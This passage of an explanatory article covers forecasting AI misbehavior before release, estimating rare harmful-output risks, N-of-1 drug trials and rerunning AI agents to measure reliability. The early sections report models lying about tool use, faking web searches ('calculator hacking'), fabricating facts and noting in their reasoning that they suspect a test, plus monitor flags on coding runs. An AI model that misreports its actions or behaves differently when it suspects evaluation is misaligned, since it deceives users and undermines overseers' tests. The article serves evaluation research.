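A tougher rival was the assumption that every rate would stay as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4 the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. These five categories show how mixed the results were, in flagged replies per 100,000:

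| Misbehavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and repeating the previous model's rate would have been much closer. But the simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while a forecast based on the previous rate would have missed the rise. A developer could reasonably use both forecasts and investigate wherever they disagree.

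The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has less evidence behind it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before that release. This is a single success, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of containing a behavior that occurs at that rate.

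### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two after the release by running GPT-5.4 again, this time on prefixes from its own real conversations. Call the resulting rate the replay. Then

actual / forecast = (actual / replay) × (replay / forecast)

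The replay uses the right conversations, so any gap between it and the actual rate comes from the simulated environment. The gap between replay and forecast comes from the prefixes, since everything else is the same. If the forecast was 10, the replay 12 and the actual rate 30, the environment accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the prefixes for a factor of 1.2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software but cannot control what users ask. However, the published figures predate the fix, so they do not measure how well the repaired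 version forecasts.

Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent reads and changes files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools. When the simulator had little information, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the judge made that mistake 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

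OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It raised no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, this suggests that such flags occur in fewer than about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks. The estimate applies only to tasks like these and to plans the monitor would recognize.

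### When the real conversations are private

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these chats and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use.

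In Williams and colleagues' version of this test, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Given any two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

The public data worked much worse for misbehavior involving tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in these six categories as in the others. WildChat is of little use for them because two thirds of the sampled chats contained at most two user messages and 3% were just a greeting. A regulator auditing the claims agent with public data would probably face the same difficulty, because real claim files are private and very different from short chats.

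### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A sample of 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that affects one query in 100,000, but it may include some where the model came close to failing. Jones and colleagues use such near misses to forecast rare failures. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's reply will show the unwanted behavior, for instance by running the query many times. They call this the elicitation probability. It can be one in a million for one query and one in ten thousand for another, even if neither has ever produced a bad reply.

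Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century, predicts how the largest of these probabilities should grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the theory allows three patterns for the extremes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, for which

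−log(−log Q(n)) = a + b × log n

when n is large. They fit this straight line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 messages from claimants for the risk that the agent reveals another customer's data. One message in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of eliciting a leak, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Making the sample ten times as large has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 messages and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The agent would then leak data about 1.7% of the time in response to the worst of the 100,000 messages, although it may never have leaked any in the test.

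Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can produce the same content in many other wordings.

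Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure the probability of any harmful reply with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. The insurer used the same correction for its large claims. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which an insurer renting its agent from a vendor would not have.

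They also showed that rewording a query can greatly change a model's chance of answering it. Phi-4, an open model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance rose to 19%. An estimate for one wording can therefore be far off when someone else asks the same question in different words.

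Angell and colleagues took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions, measured 30% of them, and accurately forecast the highest risk among the rest. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had versions in both the measured and unmeasured groups. The test shows that the method can forecast the risk of new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than forecasting the risk of new questions.

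All these forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

### How a good sample goes wrong

The most common problem is that users change. If the insurer knows how they will change, it can reweight its sample. In the earlier example, where the share of complicated files triples, counting each complicated file three times and each routine one about 0.78 times would have predicted the higher error rate. Li and colleagues build this correction into their stopping method, but it works only if the tester knows the ratio of future to sampled shares and that ratio has an upper limit. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of claim that is missing from the sample. Recent data reduces the risk of missing one, though even an unchanged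 model's rates can move a lot. In the GPT-5 series, rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions during that time.

New tools cause a related problem, because old conversations come from people who knew what the old system could do. If the insurer lets its agent send money directly, some claimants will start pressing it to pay by tonight, and last year's files contain no such messages. Williams and colleagues warn that their results cover only successive GPT-5 models and are not evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do.

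A system may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Using real conversations can make tests harder to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of cases in each group of conventional tests. But this advantage may be shrinking. In the simulation with coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI reports that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding tasks where either model mentioned suspecting a test. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

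Finally, graders can miss faults in the sample. If the insurer's checkers notice only half of the agent's errors, 150 clean files support an error rate below 4%, not 2%. Checking real cases after release will expose changed users and a poor simulation, but if the same graders do the checking, they will miss the same faults again and the forecast will look accurate.

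## Trials on one patient

A random sample shows how well a system or a treatment works on average. Some patients can also provide evidence about themselves. If a woman has had the same back pain for years and a drug acts on it within days, her doctor can give her the drug, withdraw it and give it again, and see whether the pain changes each time. An N-of-1 trial does this with the safeguards of a large drug trial. (N is the usual symbol for the number of participants.)

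*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) describes an early example from 1905, in which researchers gave patients at an asylum in Kalamazoo sleeping drugs on some nights and nothing on others. In the 1980s, Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada named the design the N-of-1 trial. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published N-of-1 trials, according to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025).

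### Four pairs of treatment periods

Suppose the doctor doubts that the drug helps this patient. The doctor and patient agree on a trial of eight two-week periods, arranged in four pairs. In each pair, the patient takes the drug for one period and a placebo, an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient, for the other. A coin toss decides which comes first. A pharmacist packs the pills so that neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which. Without this blinding, the patient's hopes could affect her pain scores.

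The patient rates her pain from 0 to 10 every evening, and the doctor averages the scores from the second week of each period. Skipping the first week gives the previous treatment time to wear off. Other trials insert a washout, a gap without active treatment, for the same purpose.

They also need a stopping rule. The patient may end any period she finds intolerable, but otherwise they will complete all four pairs. Stopping as soon as the drug looked better would repeat the mistake of the insurer that tests its agent until it gets 149 claims in a row right.

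The design suits long-lasting, fairly stable conditions and treatments whose effects come and go quickly. Chronic pain, asthma and high blood pressure often qualify. A throat infection is unsuitable because it will probably clear up before the second period. Depression is a difficult case. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020) point out in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* that its symptoms fluctuate, antidepressants can take weeks to work and withdrawal effects may last a long time.

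Here are the patient's average pain scores:

| Pair | Order | Drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug first | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | Placebo first | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | Placebo first | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| 4 | Drug first | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The mean difference is −2, so she had 2 points less pain on the drug. The four differences have a standard deviation of 0.82. Dividing this by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 0.41, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the mean. The t statistic is the mean divided by its standard error:

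t = −2 / 0.41 ≈ −4.9

If the drug did nothing and the differences followed a bell curve, a result this favorable would occur less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the drug's true effect on her runs from −3.3 to −0.7.

Four numbers are too few to check the bell-curve assumption. A randomization test does not need that assumption because it relies only on the coin tosses. If the drug did nothing, the patient would have had the same score in each period whichever pill she took, and each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The four tosses could have come out in 16 ways, and only one of them makes all four differences favor the drug, so the chance of that result is 1/16, or 6.25%. No result from four pairs can give a lower figure in this test, even if the drug removes the pain completely. A fifth pair would lower the minimum to 1/32, or about 3%.

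### What can spoil the result

Carry-over is the effect of one treatment lasting into the next period. Suppose the drug lowers pain by 2 points and half of that effect persists throughout the next period. Pain scores in a placebo period that follows the drug will then be a point too low, and the drug will seem weaker than it is. With carry-over, daily pain scores rise gradually over the first days on placebo, and placebo scores are lower after a drug period than after another placebo period. In the table, placebo scores average 6 in both cases, but this is weak evidence against carry-over because only one placebo period followed another.

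In *Comparison of Bayesian Networks, G-estimation and linear models*, Gärtner, Schneider and colleagues (2023) simulated trials of two kinds of back exercise. When the effects built up and faded gradually, every method that ignored this gave biased estimates. A model that included the gradual changes gave unbiased estimates, but it had an advantage because it assumed the same type of curve that had generated the data. Araujo and colleagues advise against statistical corrections for carry-over from the previous treatment and prefer to wait until that treatment has worn off.

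Time trends are easier to deal with. If the patient's pain falls by 1 point per period as her back heals, and she always takes the drug second, a useless drug will appear to lower her pain by 1 point. Random order makes the trend favor the drug in some pairs and the placebo in others. It can also reveal the trend. If the drug's real effect were −2, the differences would be about −3 when the drug came second and −1 when it came first. In the table, the average difference is −2 whether the drug came first or second.

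Bad days also come in runs, so 14 daily scores contain less information than 14 independent ones. Statisticians call this serial correlation or autocorrelation. An analyst who treats every daily score as independent will usually be too confident. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which about 84% of medical N-of-1 trials ignored the problem. Averaging each period into one number, as the doctor did, removes most of it. Wang and Schork (2019), in *Power and Design Issues in Crossover-Based N-Of-1 Clinical Trials*, calculated that stronger serial correlation makes a trial with 400 measurements less likely to detect a modest effect, but that switching treatments more often recovers part of the loss. Frequent switching works only if the treatment acts quickly enough.

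Finally, a trial may have too few periods. After the first two pairs, the patient's mean difference was −1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.9. The interval is wide because two differences can't reliably show how much such differences vary.

### Why other patients' results help

Suppose the doctor also knows how the drug has worked in many other patients with back pain. On average it lowered pain by only 0.5 points, and the variance of the true effect between patients was 1. For most patients, the true effect is therefore between a 2.5-point decrease in pain and a 1.5-point increase.

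This patient's result of −2 is a much larger benefit than average. The drug may suit her unusually well, or her drug periods may have happened to fall in good weeks. Both are probably true to some extent. Among patients with a measured effect of −2, more had good luck and a smaller real effect than had bad luck and a larger one, because effects near the average are more common. The best estimate for her is therefore somewhat closer to the average of −0.5.

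Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The population mean has a precision of 1. The variance of the patient's own mean is 0.41², or about 1/6, so its precision is 6:

(1 × −0.5 + 6 × −2) / (1 + 6) ≈ −1.8

Her own trial counts most in the result because it is fairly precise. If she had completed only the first pair, the same calculation would give about −1.4. The result also depends on how much patients differ. If the between-patient variance were 0.05, the four pairs would give about −0.8, because a true effect of −2 would then be very unlikely.

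Araujo and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data from 12 asthma patients who each tried two inhaled drugs in three pairs of periods. The outcome was how much air a patient could breathe out in one second. Estimated from each patient's results alone, the second drug's advantage ranged from 50 to 348 milliliters. After shrinkage, the range narrowed to 163 to 218 milliliters, because most of the apparent variation between patients was noise. The standard error for each patient fell by half, though Araujo and colleagues warn that this figure relies on approximations.

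Shrinkage is appropriate if the patient is exchangeable with the others before her trial begins. She is not exchangeable if her doctor knows that her pain comes from a rare nerve condition, and the average for ordinary back pain may then move her estimate in the wrong direction. The doctor has to choose a reference class, as the insurer did for the Ortega claim.

### Why an ordinary trial cannot identify responders

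An ordinary drug trial cannot be used to estimate the between-patient variance, because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo. Some people on the drug improve a lot and others hardly at all, and doctors often call them responders and non-responders. The statistician Stephen Senn, who wrote the 2016 paper with Araujo and Julious, has long objected to these labels. A patient may have improved because the drug suits them, because they were about to get better anyway, or because the final measurement fell on a good day. One outcome per patient is not enough to distinguish these causes. Each patient's outcome under the other treatment is missing, which is Holland's fundamental problem again.

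Munkholm and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulated trial of 30 people with depression. Everyone starts at around 25 points on a symptom scale. The average falls to 12.5 on the antidepressant sertraline and to 14.5 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups. A patient counts as a responder if their score falls by at least half.

They then added how each patient on sertraline would have fared on placebo, which no real trial of this type can observe. In one version, every patient would have ended up 2 points worse on placebo, so responders and non-responders gained the same amount from the drug. In another, the patients with the best results on sertraline would have done so well on placebo that they gained the least from the drug. The results on sertraline are the same in both versions.

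Giving each patient both treatments once is still not enough, because symptoms fluctuate. A patient who does 5 points better on the drug may simply have had a good month. Repeating the comparison shows whether the advantage lasts. If every patient goes through two pairs of periods, the expected correlation between the first difference and the second is

between-patient variance / (between-patient variance + within-patient variance)

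Here the within-patient variance measures how much one patient's difference varies from pair to pair. In the back-pain example it is 0.67 and the between-patient variance is 1, so the correlation would be 0.6. If the drug worked equally well for everyone, the correlation would be zero. With only one pair per patient, we can estimate only the total variance, 1.67, which could all be noise.

Large trials give indirect evidence of whether a drug helps some patients much more than others. If it does, scores should usually vary more on the drug than on placebo. Munkholm and colleagues compared the standard deviations in 222 antidepressant trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of the standard deviation on the drug to that on placebo was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for the change in scores during the trial. They conclude that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies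 to each patient.

That is a sensible starting point, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because even large differences in response would barely change the ratio. Suppose the effect averages 2 points and varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1.6, independently of how they would do on placebo. About one patient in ten would get no benefit, and another one in ten would gain more than 4 points. Yet the standard deviation of the scores would rise only from 8 to √(8² + 1.6²), or 8.16, a ratio of 1.02, which is inside the 95% confidence interval for the change in scores. The interval for final scores allows less variation in response, unless the patients who would do worst on placebo benefit most, which would offset the added spread in scores.

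The responder problem also affects computer models meant to match patients to treatments. Norbury and Seymour (2018), in *Response heterogeneity*, note that researchers usually train these models on responder labels from the drug group alone. The models then learn partly to predict who would have recovered without the drug. One rigorous attempt to predict recovery on a particular antidepressant was right for only about 60% of new patients.

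### Four drugs for high blood pressure

Blood pressure varies so much that doctors can learn little about a drug from one or two readings. In *Novel approaches to define responders to interventional treatment in hypertension*, doctors measured the systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual numbers) of 434 patients at two visits with no change in medication. The readings differed by 10.7 mm Hg on average.

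The PHYSIC trial in Sweden used repeated treatment to find out whether different people need different blood pressure drugs. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, Sundström, Lind and colleagues (2018) planned six treatment periods for each patient. Each patient was to take four common drugs one at a time, two of them twice, in random order. The repeated pair varied between patients so that the trial would repeat every possible pair in some of them. A week of placebo separated the periods, and neither patients nor staff knew the order. At the end of each period, patients wore a monitor that recorded their daytime blood pressure. Sundström and colleagues explain that without the repeats, a patient's better result on one drug might reflect the season or ordinary daily variation.

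The results appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 as *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs*. Of 280 patients with mild high blood pressure, 270 provided data from 1,468 periods, typically of eight weeks. The best drug differed from person to person by more than chance could explain. On average, personalized treatment could lower systolic pressure by an additional 4.4 mm Hg.

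Lisinopril and candesartan, which both act on the hormone angiotensin, had similar effects in the same person. So did hydrochlorothiazide, which makes the body excrete salt and water, and amlodipine, which relaxes blood vessels. The choice of drug mattered only between these two pairs, where individual differences were large. A doctor could therefore probably get much of the benefit by trying one drug from each pair.

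*Is there an optimal blood pressure drug for every person*, from the George Institute, where trial leader Johan Sundström also holds a post, says that for many people the right drug worked better than doubling the dose of an unmatched one and almost as well as adding a second. But the 4.4 mm Hg figure is a model's prediction for when each patient gets their best drug. The trial did not compare personalized treatment with ordinary care. I.M. Matters (2023) lists two further limitations: some patients did not take their pills reliably, and the trial tested only single drugs. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the protocol of a later trial, notes that many patients need a combination and that evidence on personalizing combinations is still lacking. An editorial quoted by MDedge called for larger trials of the same design, and eventually for longer ones that measure patients'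 health as well as their blood pressure.

### Side effects from an empty pill

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects such as muscle pain. Yet in placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants, statins caused hardly any more symptoms than placebo. This evidence comes from other people, so it doesn't show whether a statin is causing a particular patient's leg pain.

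The SAMSON trial let such patients test themselves. Its first results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020, and Howard, Wood and colleagues published the full data in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (2021). They recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks. Each received 12 bottles, one per month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained a placebo and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day in a phone app, and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill. Forty-nine completed the year.

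The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The empty bottles were essential, because they showed that the placebo made people feel worse. This is the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm from a pill causes real symptoms. Howard and colleagues measured it with a ratio:

(placebo − no tablets) / (statin − no tablets)

The result was 0.90, so about 90% of the symptoms people had from taking statins also occurred when they took a placebo.

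Howard and colleagues originally planned to calculate this ratio for each person and average the results, but the method failed. Someone who scores 10 without tablets, 10.1 on the statin and 12 on placebo has a ratio of 20, and some participants felt better on the statin than on nothing, which can make the ratio negative. Averaging the individual ratios gave 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On the advice of an independent statistician, they therefore combined everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. For one patient, the difference between two treatments is a safer measure than a ratio because it stays small when the effects are small.

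The combined figure is for the whole group, and individuals differed. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) describes some participants who had symptoms all year whatever they took, and others who had hardly any, even on the statin. A third group felt worse on both kinds of tablet. One participant may have had a true reaction to the drug.

The trial also shows why informal tests mislead. Patients tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well, so the drug can seem to cause symptoms that rise and fall by themselves. A schedule fixed in advance prevents this error, but detecting the nocebo effect still requires a placebo. In SAMSON, symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin and on 60% of those when they stopped the placebo, so rapid relief after stopping a statin is no evidence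 that the statin caused the symptoms.

Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. This is impressive for people who had not intended to restart, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have restarted anyway. The trial also tested only one statin at one dose and cannot rule out side effects that take more than a month to develop.

### When the patient can be treated only once

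Some treatments cannot be tested over repeated periods in the same patient. A gene-editing therapy permanently changes a patient's DNA, so a doctor cannot withdraw it and try again. If a laboratory designed it to correct one child's mutation, there may also be no other patients to learn from.

In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, proposed a way to evaluate such treatments. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), covers therapies tailored to individual patients with a specific genetic condition. The approach combines five kinds of evidence. Imagine a child whose liver cannot remove ammonia from the blood because one letter in a gene is wrong:

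1. Scientists know the cause of the disease, in this case the wrong letter.
2. The therapy acts on that cause by correcting the letter.
3. Doctors know the natural history, meaning how the disease develops without the treatment.
4. Tests confirm that the therapy hit its target, for example by finding the corrected gene or the working enzyme.
5. The child gets better, perhaps with lower ammonia levels and fewer stays in hospital.

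The natural history of the disease takes the place of the missing placebo period. If untreated children with this mutation almost never improve, a clear improvement soon after treatment is hard to explain any other way. But if the disease has good and bad spells, the child may have entered a good one. Evidence that the therapy corrected the gene makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the correction may have come too late to undo the damage.

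The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the framework keeps the existing legal standard, which requires at least one well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, but changes what can meet it. The FDA expects the first study in humans to be the main evidence for approval, and in some cases that study may compare patients with their own condition before treatment.

Developers may also reuse some evidence. If a company has shown that its manufacturing process works for one therapy, it can use those results to support a similar therapy made by the same process at the same site. This could save a lot of work when two therapies differ only in the mutation they correct. Evidence about safety and benefit is harder to transfer. If both therapies use the same particles to reach the liver, results from the first patient help predict delivery in the second. But an editor that targets a different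 stretch of DNA can make different unintended cuts, so developers would have to check for them with each new therapy.

Ropes & Gray mainly questions whether the FDA will follow its own guidance. In the preceding year, the agency had refused to approve several rare-disease treatments that relied on similar evidence, and had asked for conventional randomized trials instead. The firm also finds it unclear which manufacturing rules apply when the first human study serves as the main evidence for approval. The framework's scope is unsettled too. A senior FDA official said it could apply even to common diseases, but those usually have enough patients for a randomized trial, which would give stronger evidence.

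The FDA accepted comments until April 27, 2026. In mid-June its website still listed the guidance as a draft that was "not for implementation".

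## Running an AI system repeatedly on one case

The doctor in the back-pain trial had to wait for each pill to wear off and could never return the patient to exactly her starting condition. Engineers can often restore software to an exact saved state, so the claims agent can decide the Ortega claim many times from the same starting point.

An AI system run repeatedly on the same case may reach different decisions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually picks one partly at random, so two runs can diverge at any word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but some variation remains even at zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are.

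Rerunning the agent on a case that has occurred only once makes it possible to measure how often the agent errs in that exact situation, which a single decision can't show. To measure this, someone must first determine the right decision for the case. Otherwise the reruns show only how often the agent's decisions match each other.

### Testing the Ortega file

Suppose two experienced handlers agree that the insurer should pay the Ortega claim. The test then has four steps:

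1. The engineers freeze the context. They copy the claim file, the database and the agent's instructions, fix the date the agent sees, and record the exact version of the model and of every tool.
2. They choose the number of runs, K, in advance. Here K is 20.
3. They make altered copies of the file, each of which differs from the original in one respect that should not affect the decision.
4. They run the agent 20 times on each version, in random order, and restore the frozen copy before every run. Handlers mark the decisions without knowing which version produced them.

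The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Correct decisions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Claimant's message reworded | 18 |
| Form fields in a different order | 19 |
| Repair-price tool fails on the first call | 15 |
| Added remark that the customer is getting divorced | 9 |

If the remark about the divorce had no effect, a gap as wide as 19 against 9 would arise about 0.1% of the time. That is strong evidence that the remark matters, even after allowing for the four comparisons. If the failing tool had no effect, a gap as wide as 19 against 15 would arise about 18% of the time, so the insurer needs more runs to tell whether the tool failure matters.

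The test should also include a change that ought to reverse the decision, such as a policy that lapsed the day before the pipe burst. Otherwise an agent that pays every claim would pass. Changing one thing at a time shows which change caused a difference, but it misses combinations, such as a reworded message that causes trouble only when a tool also fails.

Much of this method comes from N-of-1 trials. The file serves as its own control, the order of the runs is random, and the graders are blinded. Random order matters even for software, because if the engineers ran the original on Monday and the altered copies on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model could look like an effect of the changes to the file.

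One run can affect the next unless the system is completely reset between them. The link could be a note in the agent's memory, a payment left in the database or a stored reply that the model's provider reuses. Live data can also make runs differ, because an agent that looks up repair prices today may see different ones tomorrow.

A test result can also go out of date. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose tying test evidence to one combination of model version, tools, access rights and operating environment, so that a model update or a new tool can void it. For the insurer, 19 correct runs out of 20 would describe the agent only as it was on the day of the test.

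### Measuring success and consistency

Let p be the agent's success rate on one frozen context, meaning the share of correct decisions it would make over a very large number of runs. If the runs are independent, two common measures follow from p. The chance of at least one success in k runs is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely despite their similar names. If each run has a 50% chance of success, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%.

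Pass@k is useful when failed attempts do no harm and someone can identify a successful one. For example, a programmer might ask for five versions of a function and keep the one that passes its tests. Pass@k is a poor measure of an agent that sends money, because in real use the agent will decide the Ortega claim only once, and its chance of being right is p. Pass^k is a strict test of whether p is close to 1.

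Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score, (2p − 1)², is 0 when p is 50% and rises to 1 when p is 0% or 100%. An agent that wrongly refuses Ortega in every run has a p of 0, so it gets a perfect consistency score of (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1 even though all its decisions are wrong.

Three agents can have the same average score and very different consistency:

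| The agent's success on different files | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: always right on 90%, always wrong on 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Agent B: always right on 82%, right half the time on 16%, always wrong on 2% | 90% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 0.84 |
| Agent C: right 90% of the time on every file | 90% | almost 100% | 59% | 0.64 |

Agent A is the most consistent, but no number of reruns would expose its errors to someone who did not already know the answers.

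A few runs give only a rough estimate of p on one file. If the agent gets ten out of ten right, its error rate on that file could still be as high as 26%, by the formula for clean samples. Consistency estimated from five runs also tends to be too high. On a file where the agent is right half the time, the true consistency is 0, but the average estimate is 0.2.

### More files or more runs

Suppose the insurer can afford 1,000 runs of Agent B and wants to know its average success rate. It could run 1,000 files once each or 200 files five times each. As in the drug trials, the variation has two parts. The success rate differs between files, with a variance of 0.05 for Agent B, and the outcome differs between runs on the same file, with an average variance of 0.04. With N files and R runs on each, the variance of the average is

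(0.05 + 0.04 / R) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For 1,000 files run once, that is √(0.09 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. For 200 files run five times each, it is √(0.058 / 200), or about 1.7 points. Rerunning the same files reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding new files also reduces the error from variation between files.

Real data show the same pattern. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. On average, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five for about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. That figure applies to one benchmark at a low temperature, and reruns would be more useful at settings that make the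 output more random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate a fixed number of runs on a multiple-choice test. Running every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the error from adding questions first and rewording prompts later.

The calculation changes if files are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per file:

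R = √((within-file variance × cost per file) / (between-file variance × cost per run))

If it costs $40 to have staff settle the right answer on a file and 40 cents for each run of the agent, R is about 9 for Agent B. A budget of $10,000 then covers 229 files with nine runs each, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. With one run per file, the same budget covers 247 files and the standard error is 1.9 points.

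Reruns are also the only way to tell the three agents in the table apart, because each would score about 90% in a test with one run per file. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem for a pilot. To make a claim about the Ortega file, the insurer needs many runs on that file, however many other files it has tested.

### Agents that succeed once but not every time

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions that require web searches and work with files. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 simulated airline customer service tasks, leaving out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

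One study ran every task five times and calculated twelve measures. Four cover the consistency of outcomes, actions and costs, and three cover robustness to rewording, changed data formats and failing tools. Three more compare the agent's stated confidence with its results, and two cover how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often solved it in only some of the runs.

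Most models handled reformatted data and failing tools well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, although the new versions had the same meaning, with typos and abbreviations typical of ordinary users. The result for failing tools is less reassuring than it looks, because the test software introduced faults into 20% of calls but then retried each faulty call up to three times. By the published procedure, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

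Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula counts a model as fully consistent on tasks it always fails, and weaker models have more of those.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) examines agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten, so it had both successes and failures on about four tasks in ten.

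They looked for the causes by changing one thing at a time:

- Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words helped two smaller models and hurt a third. All three still solved fewer tasks in three runs out of three than in a typical single run.
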